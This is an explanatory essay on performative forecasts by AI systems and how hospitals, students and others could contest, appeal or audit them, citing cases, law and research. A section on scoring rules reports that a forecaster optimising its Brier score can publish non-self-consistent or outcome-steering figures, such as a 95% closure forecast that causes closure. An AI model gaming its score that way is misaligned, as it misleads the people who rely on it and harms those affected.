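# Challenging, appealing and auditing forecasts that shape what they predict

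## How a forecast can change its own outcome, and what it means to contest one

A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the chance of the event it predicts. Forecasts about people are often performative because people act on them, while forecasts of natural events such as rain mostly are not. A performative forecast is self-fulfilling if people's reactions make the event more likely, and self-defeating if they make it less likely. A bank, hospital or borrower that thinks such a forecast is wrong cannot simply wait to see whether it comes true, because the forecast itself will have influenced the outcome.

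Medicine has examples of both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead clinicians to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, which can itself cause the predicted death. Hospitals also use models to flag patients who are likely to return soon after discharge. Staff then follow up with those patients, and some never need to come back. Lending forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. When a bank scores an applicant as risky and charges a higher interest rate, repayment becomes harder and default more likely. These effects can occur even when everyone acts in good faith. The mortality model will look accurate, while the readmission model will seem to have raised false alarms. This is one reason accuracy alone does not settle a dispute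 about a performative forecast.

In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not work, because any forecast published with authority would set off activity that altered the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the later history of this problem in *Performative Prediction*. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied that a published forecast can still be accurate in principle. Write R(p) for the outcome that follows when someone publishes the prediction p. If R is continuous, so that a tiny change in the published figure never makes the outcome jump, then R(p) = p for at least one p, and that prediction comes true after publication (later sections call this a self-consistent forecast; where the response does jump, there may be none). The standard theory of machine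 learning assumed that a model's predictions don't affect the data, until Perdomo and colleagues dropped the assumption in 2020 and founded the study of "performative prediction". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude from that work that a predictor can do well either by learning what the world is like or by steering the world towards what it predicts.

### What AI forecasters can now do

A forecast can't change much unless people trust it, and people have begun to trust forecasts from AI systems. An AI forecaster is usually a general language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that takes it through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes asking one built by the start-up FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After two minutes it had launched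 three subsidiary agents and read 16 websites, and after five it gave a probability of 7%, with its reasons.

During 2026, AI models began to match or beat some of the best human forecasters. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced that humans still outperformed AI models and projected that the models would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. "Superforecasters" is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for exceptionally skilled forecasters. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some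 of the best human forecasters* reported that one man in Texas built the winning system, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 that autumn, the best specialised AI 68.8 and an ordinary human forecast 62.8. Someone who answers "50%" to every question scores 50, and someone who is always certain and always right scores 100. The typical superforecaster and the best AI are therefore still closer to 50 than to 100.

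It is less clear how far such results apply to a forecast that some institution will close. The superforecasters' answers date from 2024 and concern different questions, so the institute relies on a statistical extrapolation that it admits grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the matter, objects in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and nobody has yet tested AI forecasters rigorously over periods of years.

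Benchmark and tournament questions tend to concern things like oil prices and interest rates, which a contestant's entry barely affects. A good record on them is evidence that a system can forecast events it has little influence over, but it is not much evidence of how the system does when its own announcement helps cause the outcome. That task requires something closer to a conditional forecast, which predicts the outcome under each possible response, such as "if lenders renew" and "if they do not". In tests about a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts consulted for that post thought the systems still trailed the top superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* relays claims by Cassi, a British start-up, that it is confident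 in its conditional forecasts and already provides them to paying institutions. The vendor's confidence is weak evidence until there are results from a benchmark of this skill that the institute is preparing.

Customers are already buying AI forecasts. A founder quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* says hedge funds are the quickest buyers. Another start-up, Mantic, supplies a large American company with scenarios of future regulation and has worked for the British government. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane, whose company sells such forecasts, thinks they probably already have a small effect on markets because customers use them when they trade.

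The price of forecasts may matter more than their prestige. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* introduces Autocast, a Metaculus tool that will forecast more or less any question a user asks. At such prices, someone could publish a closure forecast for every hospital, college and employer in a country, including the many that analysts never thought worth forecasting.

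### Disputes without a procedure

Closure forecasts already provoke disputes. In 2019 Edmit, a start-up that advised on colleges, planned to publish projections of how many years 946 private American colleges had until they could run out of money and close. Inside Higher Ed's *Private colleges convinced company to scuttle release of list* (2019) describes a flurry of calls and emails from colleges and their representatives shortly before the release. A lawyer for one college wrote that any statement that it faced an imminent risk of closure would be false, and that publication "would be grossly irresponsible and would cause great harm to the college". Edmit's two founders dropped the list. The company said in The Hechinger Report that the legal threats came from Utica College and that a small company could not take the risk.

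The fear of harm was reasonable. Applicants who read that a college may close have good cause to enrol elsewhere, and a college that depends on tuition then loses income. The projections also had some support. New America's *College Finance Data Can Help Regulators Protect Students* includes a check on ten colleges in the dataset that had closed by May 2020, and Edmit's model put all ten at high or very high risk. This evidence is limited, because one college in New America's table of closures had announced its closure in March 2019, months before the planned release, and because a count of closures leaves out the high-risk colleges that stayed open. Still, the threat succeeded without the college having to show that its projection was wrong, and students lost a warning that may have been sound. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's *The Oddsmakers of the College Deathwatch*, an editor at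 Johns Hopkins University Press recalls wondering whether his own project with higher-education scholars was heading for a similar legal fight.

American hospitals now appear on lists of the same sort. The Cecil G. Sheps Center, a health-research centre, identified 338 rural hospitals as at risk of dropping services or closing under federal funding cuts. The Lown Institute's *These top critical access hospitals are at risk of closure* repeats that figure beside its own ranking. Four senators cited the centre's analysis in a June 2025 letter warning against the cuts, and WFIU/WTIU News' *Rural hospitals address workforce challenges, future of Medicaid funding* (2026) identifies Daviess Community Hospital as one of 12 in Indiana on the list. Such a warning can make closures either less or more likely. The senators presumably hoped it would help stop the cuts and so prevent the closures, while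 a nurse at a listed hospital might read it and start applying for jobs elsewhere.

Hospital leaders have responded through the press, the best channel available to them. After the campaign group Public Citizen flagged St. James Hospital in Hornell, New York, as at risk, the hospital's chief executive said it had no plans to reduce services and pointed to its partnership with a larger health system (*Hornell hospital flagged at risk*, 2026). In Virginia, VCU Health's head, Marlon Levy, objected more specifically to a commission's account of the system's South Hill hospital. In WTVR's *Rural Americans fight to keep local hospitals open amid closure fears*, he concedes that the hospital's standalone finances look weak but objects that it does not operate on its own.

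A proper procedure would have to handle cases like this invented one. An AI forecaster that lenders and staff trust publishes the chance that a town's hospital will close within two years. If the figure is below 50%, the lenders renew their loans and the true chance of closure is 10%. If it is 50% or more, the lenders withdraw and the true chance is 95%.

### Four things the hospital could ask for

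Suppose the forecaster in this invented case has published a figure on the wrong side of that line. The affected parties are all those whose prospects the forecast changes, whether or not they appear in it: the hospital, its nurses, its patients and the shops across the road. Any of them might want one of four things, which are easy to confuse.

- They might want reasons. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions on a proposed Australian framework for AI ethics, many of which treated explanation as a precondition of everything else: people have to know that a decision exists and why it came out as it did before they can judge whether to fight it. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed the research literature and ask for more, namely a justification of why the result is a good one. The hospital would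 want to know which accounts the forecaster used and what it assumed about the lenders.
- They might want a correction, which means that the forecaster itself mends a particular error. Perhaps it used last year's accounts, or missed a loan that a bank has already renewed, or, as in Levy's complaint, treated one campus of a large system as if it were on its own. Submissions in the Australian study saw a practical advantage in this kind of internal review, because the organisation that runs a system is often best placed to reverse its results. The drawback is that the forecaster judges its own work.
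- They might want an appeal, in which someone other than the people who made the forecast reconsiders it. The hospital need not have found a slip in the data; it may think that the forecaster weighed sound data badly. Such a reviewer is of little use without power, and Alfrink and colleagues stress that whoever answers a challenge needs both the authority and the capability to change the earlier result.
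- They might want an external audit, an independent examination of the forecaster's methods, records and effects. An audit need not start from anyone's complaint, and this is its main attraction. If the forecaster overstates the risk for all small rural hospitals, no single hospital can tell from its own case. The Australian submissions made the same point about discrimination and training data, and some added that the burden of challenge should not rest on the victims alone.

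Getting one of these four does not guarantee the others. A forecaster can fully explain a forecast without changing anything, and an audit can expose a bias two years after the hospital has closed. The lawyer who wrote to Edmit asked for none of the four and instead demanded silence, which requires no finding about whether the forecast is any good.

### Contesting a forecast, and working around it

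A forecast or decision is contestable if those it affects can dispute it on stated grounds and get it reconsidered. Contestability differs from recourse, which computer scientists use to mean advice on how to get a better result by changing one's own situation. Lyons and colleagues trace the term "recourse" to Ustun and colleagues, whose software lists the changes that would flip a model's decision about a person. Lyons and colleagues also report an objection from Venkatasubramanian and Alfano that recourse in this narrow sense assumes the original decision was correct. For example, a bank offers recourse when it tells a rejected applicant to pay off two credit cards and reapply, but if the cards belong to somebody else, the applicant needs a way to contest the decision.

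Recourse has special weaknesses when a forecast is performative. The invented hospital might be advised to build up its reserves or join a larger system. Either would take years, and lenders are leaving now, partly because of the published figure, so the hospital would be left to make up for damage that the forecast is doing. Recourse can also improve a score without improving the prospects behind it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model predicts a student's success partly from the number of books at home. But if the hospital really is failing for reasons of its own, good advice will probably help it more than a hearing.

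The hospital also has to choose whether to challenge the forecaster or a lender. The Australian framework would let people challenge the "use or output" of an algorithm. Here the output is the forecast, and the use is what a lender does with it. The hospital could accept the forecast and still contest the lender's decision, for example because the loan has good security or because the lender promised to look at more than one source. Similarly, a family can accept a doctor's estimate of the odds and still dispute the decision to stop treatment. A successful challenge to one lender would leave the forecast in place for other lenders and nurses to read, though even a successful challenge to the forecaster would not oblige anyone to lend.

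Research on contestability has mostly dealt with decisions, where one organisation has power over an identifiable person and can reverse what it did. A forecaster that only publishes forecasts can respond to a challenge by saying that it has not refused anyone a loan. This defence has some merit, but less when the forecaster can foresee the refusals as well as anyone. The two challenges are also linked. If the hypothetical hospital persuades its lenders to renew, its chance of closure falls to 10%, and the published figure becomes wrong even if it was right when it was published.

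## Deciding which forecasts can be challenged, and by whom

A review procedure can't cover every forecast. Most of the forecasts that AI makes easy to produce will harm nobody, because nobody will act on them. The procedure's designers therefore have to set a threshold of influence above which affected parties may challenge a forecast. They could borrow a test from American information law, European data protection law or the theory of performative prediction. The choice matters because a forecast can pass one test and fail another.

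### Impact on important decisions

The Information Quality Act of 2000 requires American federal agencies to set quality standards for the information they publish. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies government procedure, explains the rules in *Information Quality Act*. Information counts as "influential" if the agency can reasonably determine that it has, or will have, a "clear and substantial impact on important public policies or important private sector decisions". Influential information must be reproducible, meaning that independent analysts who apply the same methods to the same data should get similar results. Scientific assessments face stricter peer review if their impact could exceed $500 million in a year, or if they are novel or controversial.

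A forecaster can apply this test before publishing by asking whether lenders or governments are likely to use the forecast. But the test is vague, and publishers apply it to their own forecasts. The dollar threshold is clearer, but it would miss almost every small hospital, even where the closure would be the worst thing to happen to the town in decades. The peer-review rules also exempt financial and actuarial information, which might well cover a closure forecast built from a hospital's accounts. The Act binds only federal agencies, so AI start-ups don't have to apply the test.

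### Reliance by a third party

The European Union's Court of Justice looked instead at what the recipient does with a forecast. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and passes it to banks. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The dispute was over whether a score counts as a decision, since the bank, not SCHUFA, refuses the loan.

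In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself a decision where the bank "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's reasoning that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", and that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would create a "lacuna in legal protection". Both companies could then deny responsibility, the bank because it had not calculated the score and SCHUFA because it had not refused anyone. The law firm Bristows adds, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, that the Court read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it.

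The same reasoning would apply to a forecaster that only publishes its forecasts. In the invented hospital case, the lenders follow the published figure every time, so they rely on it about as heavily as they could.

The test has two weaknesses, though. First, small amounts of reliance can add up. A hundred nurses who each give a closure forecast a little weight could leave a hospital without enough staff to stay open, even if none of them relies on it strongly. Second, people can rely on a forecast that doesn't change what they do. If the lenders would have read the same accounts and withdrawn their loans anyway, high closure figures and withdrawn loans would still go together. To tell these situations apart, a reviewer needs to know what would have happened without the forecast.

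### Measured effect

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure that makes this comparison. They wrote it for digital platforms such as video sites, but it carries over to forecasters. A firm's performative power is

$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{dist}\left(z(u), z_f(u)\right)\right]$$

Here U is the set of people or bodies the firm might affect, and F is the set of actions open to it. For each member u, z(u) is their current situation and z_f(u) is what it would be if the firm took action f. The function "dist" measures how far apart the two situations are, E averages over chance, and "sup" selects the action with the largest effect. P is therefore the most the firm could change the situation of the average member of U through any one action.

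For the invented hospital, U contains only the hospital, z is its chance of closing within two years, and the possible actions are publishing any figure from 0% to 100%. If the lenders would renew without a forecast, the chance of closing starts at 10%, and publishing a figure of 50% or more raises it to 95%, so P = 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. If the lenders would withdraw without a forecast, the chance starts at 95%, and publishing a figure below 50% lowers it to 10%, so P is again 0.85.

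P depends on what the forecaster could do, regardless of what it did. If the lenders were going to renew anyway and the forecaster published 10%, the forecast changed nothing, but the forecaster's power is still 0.85. Performative power is therefore better suited to deciding which forecasters must offer a review procedure than to deciding which particular forecasts did damage.

P also depends heavily on the choice of group. Suppose U contains 100 hospitals and only this one has lenders who follow the forecaster. Then P falls to 0.0085, and a threshold based on the average would exclude the one hospital that needs the procedure. Hardt and colleagues leave open how a regulator should choose the group, the actions and the outcome. When a single hospital complains, it makes sense for the group to contain only that hospital.

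An investigator doesn't need to find the most consequential action, because the measured effect of any one action gives a lower bound on P. For example, earlier research on search advertising had found that moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing. Adverts in the second slot averaged about 0.023 clicks, so the search engine could shift clicks by at least 21%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner sketch a similar calculation for Google's power over a rival shopping-comparison site:

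- Experiments found that pushing a result down from first place can cost it up to 66% of its clicks. They cut this effect by a fifth to allow for time spent in second place.
- They suppose that 80% of the site's search referrals come from Google, and 70% of those while the site ranks in the top two.
- Multiplying, 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 gives about 30% of the site's incoming traffic.

The same arithmetic would work for a forecaster. If lenders holding 70% of the invented hospital's debt read the forecast, and a high figure leads them to withdraw 40% of what they lend, the forecaster can reduce the hospital's borrowing by 28%.

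However, forecasts are harder to experiment on than adverts. Nobody would let an investigator publish random closure figures to see which hospitals failed. With enough forecasts, the investigator could compare hospitals just below a cut-off with similar ones just above it, but collecting the outcomes would take years, too late to help a hospital whose loans are due this month. The advertising estimates also assume that one user's clicks don't influence another's. But several lenders may leave because the first one did, so a test on a single lender could badly understate the effect.

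Competition reduces performative power, and in one model in *Performative Power*, two firms offering perfect substitutes can reduce it to zero. This is reassuring if lenders consult several independent forecasters, but less so if five AI forecasters built on similar models all publish 60%. Withdrawing any one of the five forecasts would change nothing, so each forecaster would appear to have little power by itself, even though together they might cause the hospital to close. A reviewer would have to measure their power as a group.

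High power isn't evidence of wrongdoing, since a forecast that prompts a rescue can have as much power as one that prompts lenders to withdraw. Hardt and colleagues treat power and harm as separate and offer their measure of power as a way to flag situations for further investigation.

Reliance is probably the best of these tests for an individual challenge, because a hospital can often prove it easily, for instance with a bank's letter that cites the forecast. Likely impact is useful earlier, when a forecaster is deciding whether to prepare for challenges. Measured effect is most useful when an auditor has many cases to compare, or when the forecaster denies that its forecasts influence anyone.

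### Rights that need an addressee

A forecast that passes all these tests may still fall outside existing rights. The SCHUFA ruling dealt with a probability calculated from personal data about an identified person, and hospitals, towns and markets aren't persons in that sense. If SCHUFA published the chance that a hospital would close, every lender in Germany could rely on it and the hospital would have no claim under Article 22.

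The *EU AI Act* has a similar limit. Its Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, points out. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human took part. But the duty to explain falls on whoever used the system to decide, and Article 86 itself gives no right to have the decision reconsidered.

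Suppose the invented hospital were in the EU and one of its nurses was refused a mortgage because the bank's AI system marked her down for having an employer that might close. She could use Article 86 to ask the bank to explain the refusal, but not to make the forecaster explain the closure figure. The hospital could not use Article 86 at all.

On a plain reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed parts of the Act in July, but the amended timetable, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. For systems like credit scoring, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, according to the compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86*.

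A bank could object that the rules classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed, so no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027 and Article 86 cannot apply before then. But the reason the Omnibus gives for the delay is that technical standards and the national bodies that check compliance are late, and a bank needs neither to explain why it refused a mortgage. The plain reading seems better, though anyone who relies on it before December 2027 can expect it to be disputed.

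### Who may bring a challenge

Standing is the entitlement to bring a challenge, and without it a person can't challenge even a forecast that meets the threshold. The US Information Quality Act lets affected parties ask an agency for corrections, but according to ACUS, attempts to enforce this in court have uniformly failed. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the salt industry's association had no standing, because it had not been injured by any failure to publish accurate information and the Act gave nobody an individual right to such information. The states in *West Virginia v. EPA* established standing more easily because the rule they challenged placed demands on them directly. A procedure for challenging forecasts would have to state explicitly that a change in someone's prospects is a sufficient injury.

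A body named in a forecast should have standing automatically once the forecast passes the threshold. Standing is harder to decide for the nurses, patients and shopkeepers, and the best evidence on how such people fare comes from disputes over AI systems more generally. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 real disputes in which people made explicit demands of those who build, use or govern AI. They found the cases through an incident database, earlier academic collections and the press, and recorded who complained, how the other side responded and the outcome.

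The challengers were affected individuals, public-interest groups, collectives of workers or professionals, and sometimes regulators. People tended to get a remedy when someone had documented the harm well and could trace it to an identifiable decision. For example, the dispute over the algorithm that graded British A-level students in 2020 ended within the year because the harm was immediate, everyone knew who was responsible, and another way of grading was available. Diffuse harms were harder to contest. Job applicants accused Workday, which sells screening software to employers, of discrimination. A court rejected Workday's defence that its customers made the hiring decisions, but the alleged harm involved thousands of applicants and many employers, and the case remains unresolved.

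Organisations also obstruct challenges. Some denied responsibility, played down the harm or defended the algorithm as better than the alternatives. Others disputed the challenger's right to complain, kept information secret, or conceded a little and delayed the rest. Idaho claimed that the formula behind its Medicaid care budgets was a trade secret. People whose budgets had been cut then argued that they had no meaningful chance to contest the cuts, which worked better than attacking a formula they couldn't see. They secured a replacement for the formula in 2017, but the state had not fully introduced it by 2026.

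Group challenges brought in money, expertise and publicity that individuals lacked, but Pi and colleagues found that a strong coalition couldn't make up for having no enforceable remedy. Campaigns did worst when the harm had yet to happen and the demand threatened the institution's core interests. This puts people challenging forecasts at a disadvantage, because they have to act before the closure they fear. The sample includes only visible disputes in which somebody made a demand of somebody identifiable, so it can't show how often people with diffuse harms never complain. Many of the disputes also concern chatbots, facial recognition or decisions about individuals, not published forecasts.

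The findings still support letting representative bodies bring challenges. A shop across the road from the hypothetical hospital might lose a tenth of its trade, a significant loss but far too small to justify paying for a dispute about hospital finance. A union, a patients' association or the town council could bring one challenge on behalf of everyone affected. Any such body should have to show that it represents people whose prospects the forecast changed. Otherwise, organisations that merely dislike the forecaster will fill the procedure with challenges.

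Standing also has to cover forecasts that are too optimistic. A nurse who turned down another job because the published figure was 8% has as good a complaint as the hospital would have about a figure of 60%, and she needs standing of her own because the hospital won't complain on her behalf.

A rival hospital may know the local market better than anyone, but it may also want lenders to the hospital in the forecast to panic. A competing forecaster has similar knowledge and a similar motive. It seems reasonable to let rivals submit evidence in somebody else's challenge if they declare their interest, but to let them bring their own challenge only when the forecast changes their prospects in some way other than losing them a commercial advantage. A neighbouring hospital that would have to absorb 10,000 extra patients would qualify.

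### Forecasts that nobody publishes

When Edmit gave in to legal threats and dropped its list, the students had nobody to appeal to. If people can challenge only published forecasts, the only pressure on a forecaster is to stay silent, since it can avoid every dispute about closures by withholding its gloomy figures.

However, a general right to challenge non-publication would be unworkable. The number of forecasts a firm hasn't published is unlimited, and a private firm normally has no duty to publish any of them. An unpublished forecast also seems to fall below any threshold of influence, since it has influenced nobody.

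That last point is wrong about forecasts that only some people receive. Suppose the invented forecaster never publishes its 60% but sells it to the hospital's six lenders. The lenders withdraw, and the nurses find out when their wages stop. The American guidelines cover information only when an agency distributes it to the public, so a private-sector version of that rule would not cover this case. The SCHUFA test would, because SCHUFA's scores went to banks. When deciding whether a forecast can be challenged, "publishing" should include giving it to anyone likely to act on it.

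A narrower right would be enough for forecasts that nobody outside the firm has seen. If a forecaster announces a forecast but withholds it after the subject complains, affected parties could ask for the reason and for a review by someone the subject hasn't threatened. Sometimes the forecaster will have a good reason. In the invented case, publishing a figure above the line would raise the chance of closure to 95%, and a forecaster could reasonably decline to do that. A letter from the subject's lawyer is a much worse reason, and students or nurses should at least be able to find out if that was why the forecast was withheld.

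### The objection that a forecast is protected opinion

A private forecaster in the United States might reject all of this by arguing that a forecast is an opinion about the future and that the First Amendment protects opinions. Credit-rating agencies have made this argument for decades, with some success. In *Jefferson County School District v. Moody's* (1999), Moody's had described a Colorado district's financial outlook as negative while the district was selling bonds. The district said that buyers cancelled their orders and that it had to pay more interest. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of its claim, treating the statement as protected opinion. AI companies have begun to make related arguments. According to Pi and colleagues, Character.AI has claimed that its chatbot's output is protected speech and not a product. Even the Information Quality Act guidelines exempt information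 that an agency clearly presents as opinion.

One reply is that protection depends on the audience. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009), a federal court in New York refused, early in the case, to protect ratings sent only to a select group of investors. A closure figure sold to six lenders looks more like those ratings than like a newspaper editorial.

A forecast rests on facts, even though the probability itself is an opinion. A hospital's survival doesn't prove that a 60% chance of closure was wrong. But the statement "the bank has not renewed its loan" is either true or false, and if it is false, it is still a mistake even when the forecast is called an opinion.

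The most important reply for a review procedure is that the rating-agency cases were about whether someone could make the agency pay damages. A challenge need not lead to damages or stop the forecaster from publishing. A forecaster can agree to hear challenges, and lenders can refuse to buy from one that doesn't. A regulator can also bar lenders from relying on forecasts that nobody can contest, which regulates lending rather than the forecaster's speech.

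These replies don't fully answer the objection. A law that forced forecasters to disclose their reasons would itself raise free-speech problems in America, and a threshold based only on influence would let the state impose more procedure on speakers simply because more people believe them. It would cover a trusted local newspaper columnist who wrote that the hospital was finished. This is another reason to base the threshold on reliance rather than on influence in general. Compulsory review could apply only where lenders or similar bodies routinely use a forecast in their decisions. The columnist would then be exempt even if the whole town believed her, and the hospital would have to respond publicly, for example in a letter to the editor.

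## What a challenger can claim is wrong with a forecast

Inaccuracy is the most obvious complaint about a forecast, and the best one when the forecast can't affect the outcome, as with rain. A performative forecast can affect the outcome, so it can do great damage and still be perfectly accurate.

### When the harmful forecast is also the accurate one

The invented hospital's lenders react to the published forecast, so its chance of closure is 10% if the forecast is below 50% and 95% if it is 50% or higher. Forecasts of 10% and 95% are therefore both self-consistent, meaning that each would be right if published.

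One might hope that a good measure of accuracy would at least favour the harmless forecast. The usual measure is the Brier score: the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over forecasts, so that lower is better. Suppose a forecaster publishes f, and the chance of the event after publication is p. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected score into two parts:

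$$(p - f)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

The squared term is the forecaster's error. The term p(1 − p) is the uncertainty that remains even when the figure is exactly right. It is largest when p is 50% and falls to zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. A weather forecaster can reduce only the error, but the hospital's forecaster can also reduce the uncertainty, because the figure it publishes determines p.

| Published figure | Chance of closure afterwards | Expected Brier score |
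|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.18 |
| 60% | 95% | 0.17 |
| 75% | 95% | 0.0875 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |

A forecaster that wants the best score should therefore publish 95%, which will probably close the hospital. Even a forecast of 75%, which is wrong by 20 percentage points, scores slightly better than an exactly correct forecast of 10%. The hospital also takes a risk if it complains that a published 60% is inaccurate, because the forecaster could fix the error by raising the figure to 95%.

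A forecaster's good record doesn't refute the hospital's complaint either. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 80% of the events it forecasts at 80% happen. In a group of a hundred hospitals like the invented one, about 95 will close if the forecaster publishes a 95% chance of closure for each, and about 10 will close if it publishes 10%. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated in both cases, so no statistical test of calibration would detect the 85 or so extra closures that the higher forecast causes.

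*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster with enough cases to learn from can always find a calibrated way of forecasting, however people react, provided that it may choose at random between figures. The paper also proves that calibrated forecasts can be almost useless. In its example, the true chance is one point above any published figure up to 50% and one point below any higher figure, so no single figure matches the chance that results from publishing it. A forecaster that picks at random between 50% and a figure slightly above it will pass the calibration tests, but its expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Publishing 0% or 100% would cut that error to 0.01.

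Perdomo concludes that to get a low squared error, a forecaster has to steer events as well as match them. In the hospital case, that means steering towards closure. Calibration doesn't distinguish the two hospital forecasts, and the worse one gets the better Brier score. Perdomo notes that one could score a forecaster on the outcome itself, such as whether the hospital survives, but then somebody has to decide which outcomes the forecaster should pursue.

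A forecaster aiming for a good score may not publish a self-consistent figure. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study rules like the Brier score, which reward forecasters for reporting what they believe as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. They prove that when it does, under fairly mild assumptions, the report with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent. A small misstatement lowers the score very little, because the error is squared, but it can make the outcome noticeably easier to predict.

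In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers react so that the true chance becomes

$$R(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

The self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. But publishing 100% gives the best expected Brier score, 0.054, and makes the chance of a run 94.6%. A forecaster can also improve the expected score by understating the risk. Suppose the invented hospital's lenders reacted gradually, so that the chance of closure was 15% plus half the published figure. The only self-consistent forecast would be 30%, with an expected score of 0.21. Publishing 0% would make the chance 15% and improve the expected score to 0.15, but any nurse who believed the forecast would underestimate the risk of closure.

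These results assume that the forecaster chooses its figure to score well, which many won't do. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some training methods, such as repeatedly refitting a forecaster to the data its last forecasts produced, lead to self-consistent forecasts or close to them. But the distortion can also arise without anyone intending it. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists several ways this could happen, including economic competition, where the forecasters with the best scores win the customers.

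The hospital has a better argument about accuracy if it can show what estimate the evidence supported before the forecaster allowed for the effect of publishing. If the lenders were about to renew, that estimate was 10%, and the forecaster's 95% was right only because the forecaster published it. The argument fails if the lenders were already leaving, because the estimate was then 95% even without the effect of publishing.

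### Wrong inputs and missing evidence

A challenger who can't fault the result may still be able to fault the way the forecaster reached it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, look for evidence that should make a decision maker reverse a decision by its own standards. Suppose a bank wants to lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is above a threshold τ. It ought to lend if

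$$p(x) > \tau$$

where x stands for the true facts about the applicant and p(x) for the chance that someone with those facts repays. What the bank actually checks is whether

$$\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$$

where x̃ stands for the facts in its records and p̂ for its model's estimate. The bank can go wrong because its records are wrong, because its model is wrong, or because x leaves out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues find a ground of challenge in each. They write about decisions about individuals, so the grounds need some adjustment before a hospital can use them.

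A challenger can claim that a forecast used incorrect feature values, meaning that the records were wrong and the correct values would have reversed the decision. For example, a bank may have collected the court records of someone else with the same name. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people should be able to see the data about them and run the model on corrected values, to find out whether an error changed the decision.

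The invented forecaster might have listed a loan as due in March when a bank had already renewed it. Deciding when such an error matters is harder, because a forecaster that only publishes a probability leaves its readers to set their own thresholds for acting on it. A correction from 52% to 48% would keep the lenders, while one from 90% to 70% wouldn't change any lender's decision. But the nurses may react to every percentage point, and the forecaster may not know anyone's threshold. The simplest rule is probably to accept a challenge to any error whose correction would noticeably change the figure, and to deal first with errors whose correction might move it across a known threshold.

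Checking the inputs is different too. A loan applicant is usually the best authority on her own salary, but no one has the same authority on a hospital's closure, which depends on the hospital's accounts, the lenders' intentions and perhaps a state budget that hasn't passed yet. Much of this information is public, though, so the forecaster can often publish its inputs without invading anyone's privacy, and a nurse or a journalist can check them.

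Neglected overruling evidence is evidence about something the decision maker never considered, and considering it would have reversed the decision. A student accused of cheating might produce her essay's drafts and version history, without having to dispute anything in the original file. Marlon Levy made this kind of complaint about the South Hill hospital.

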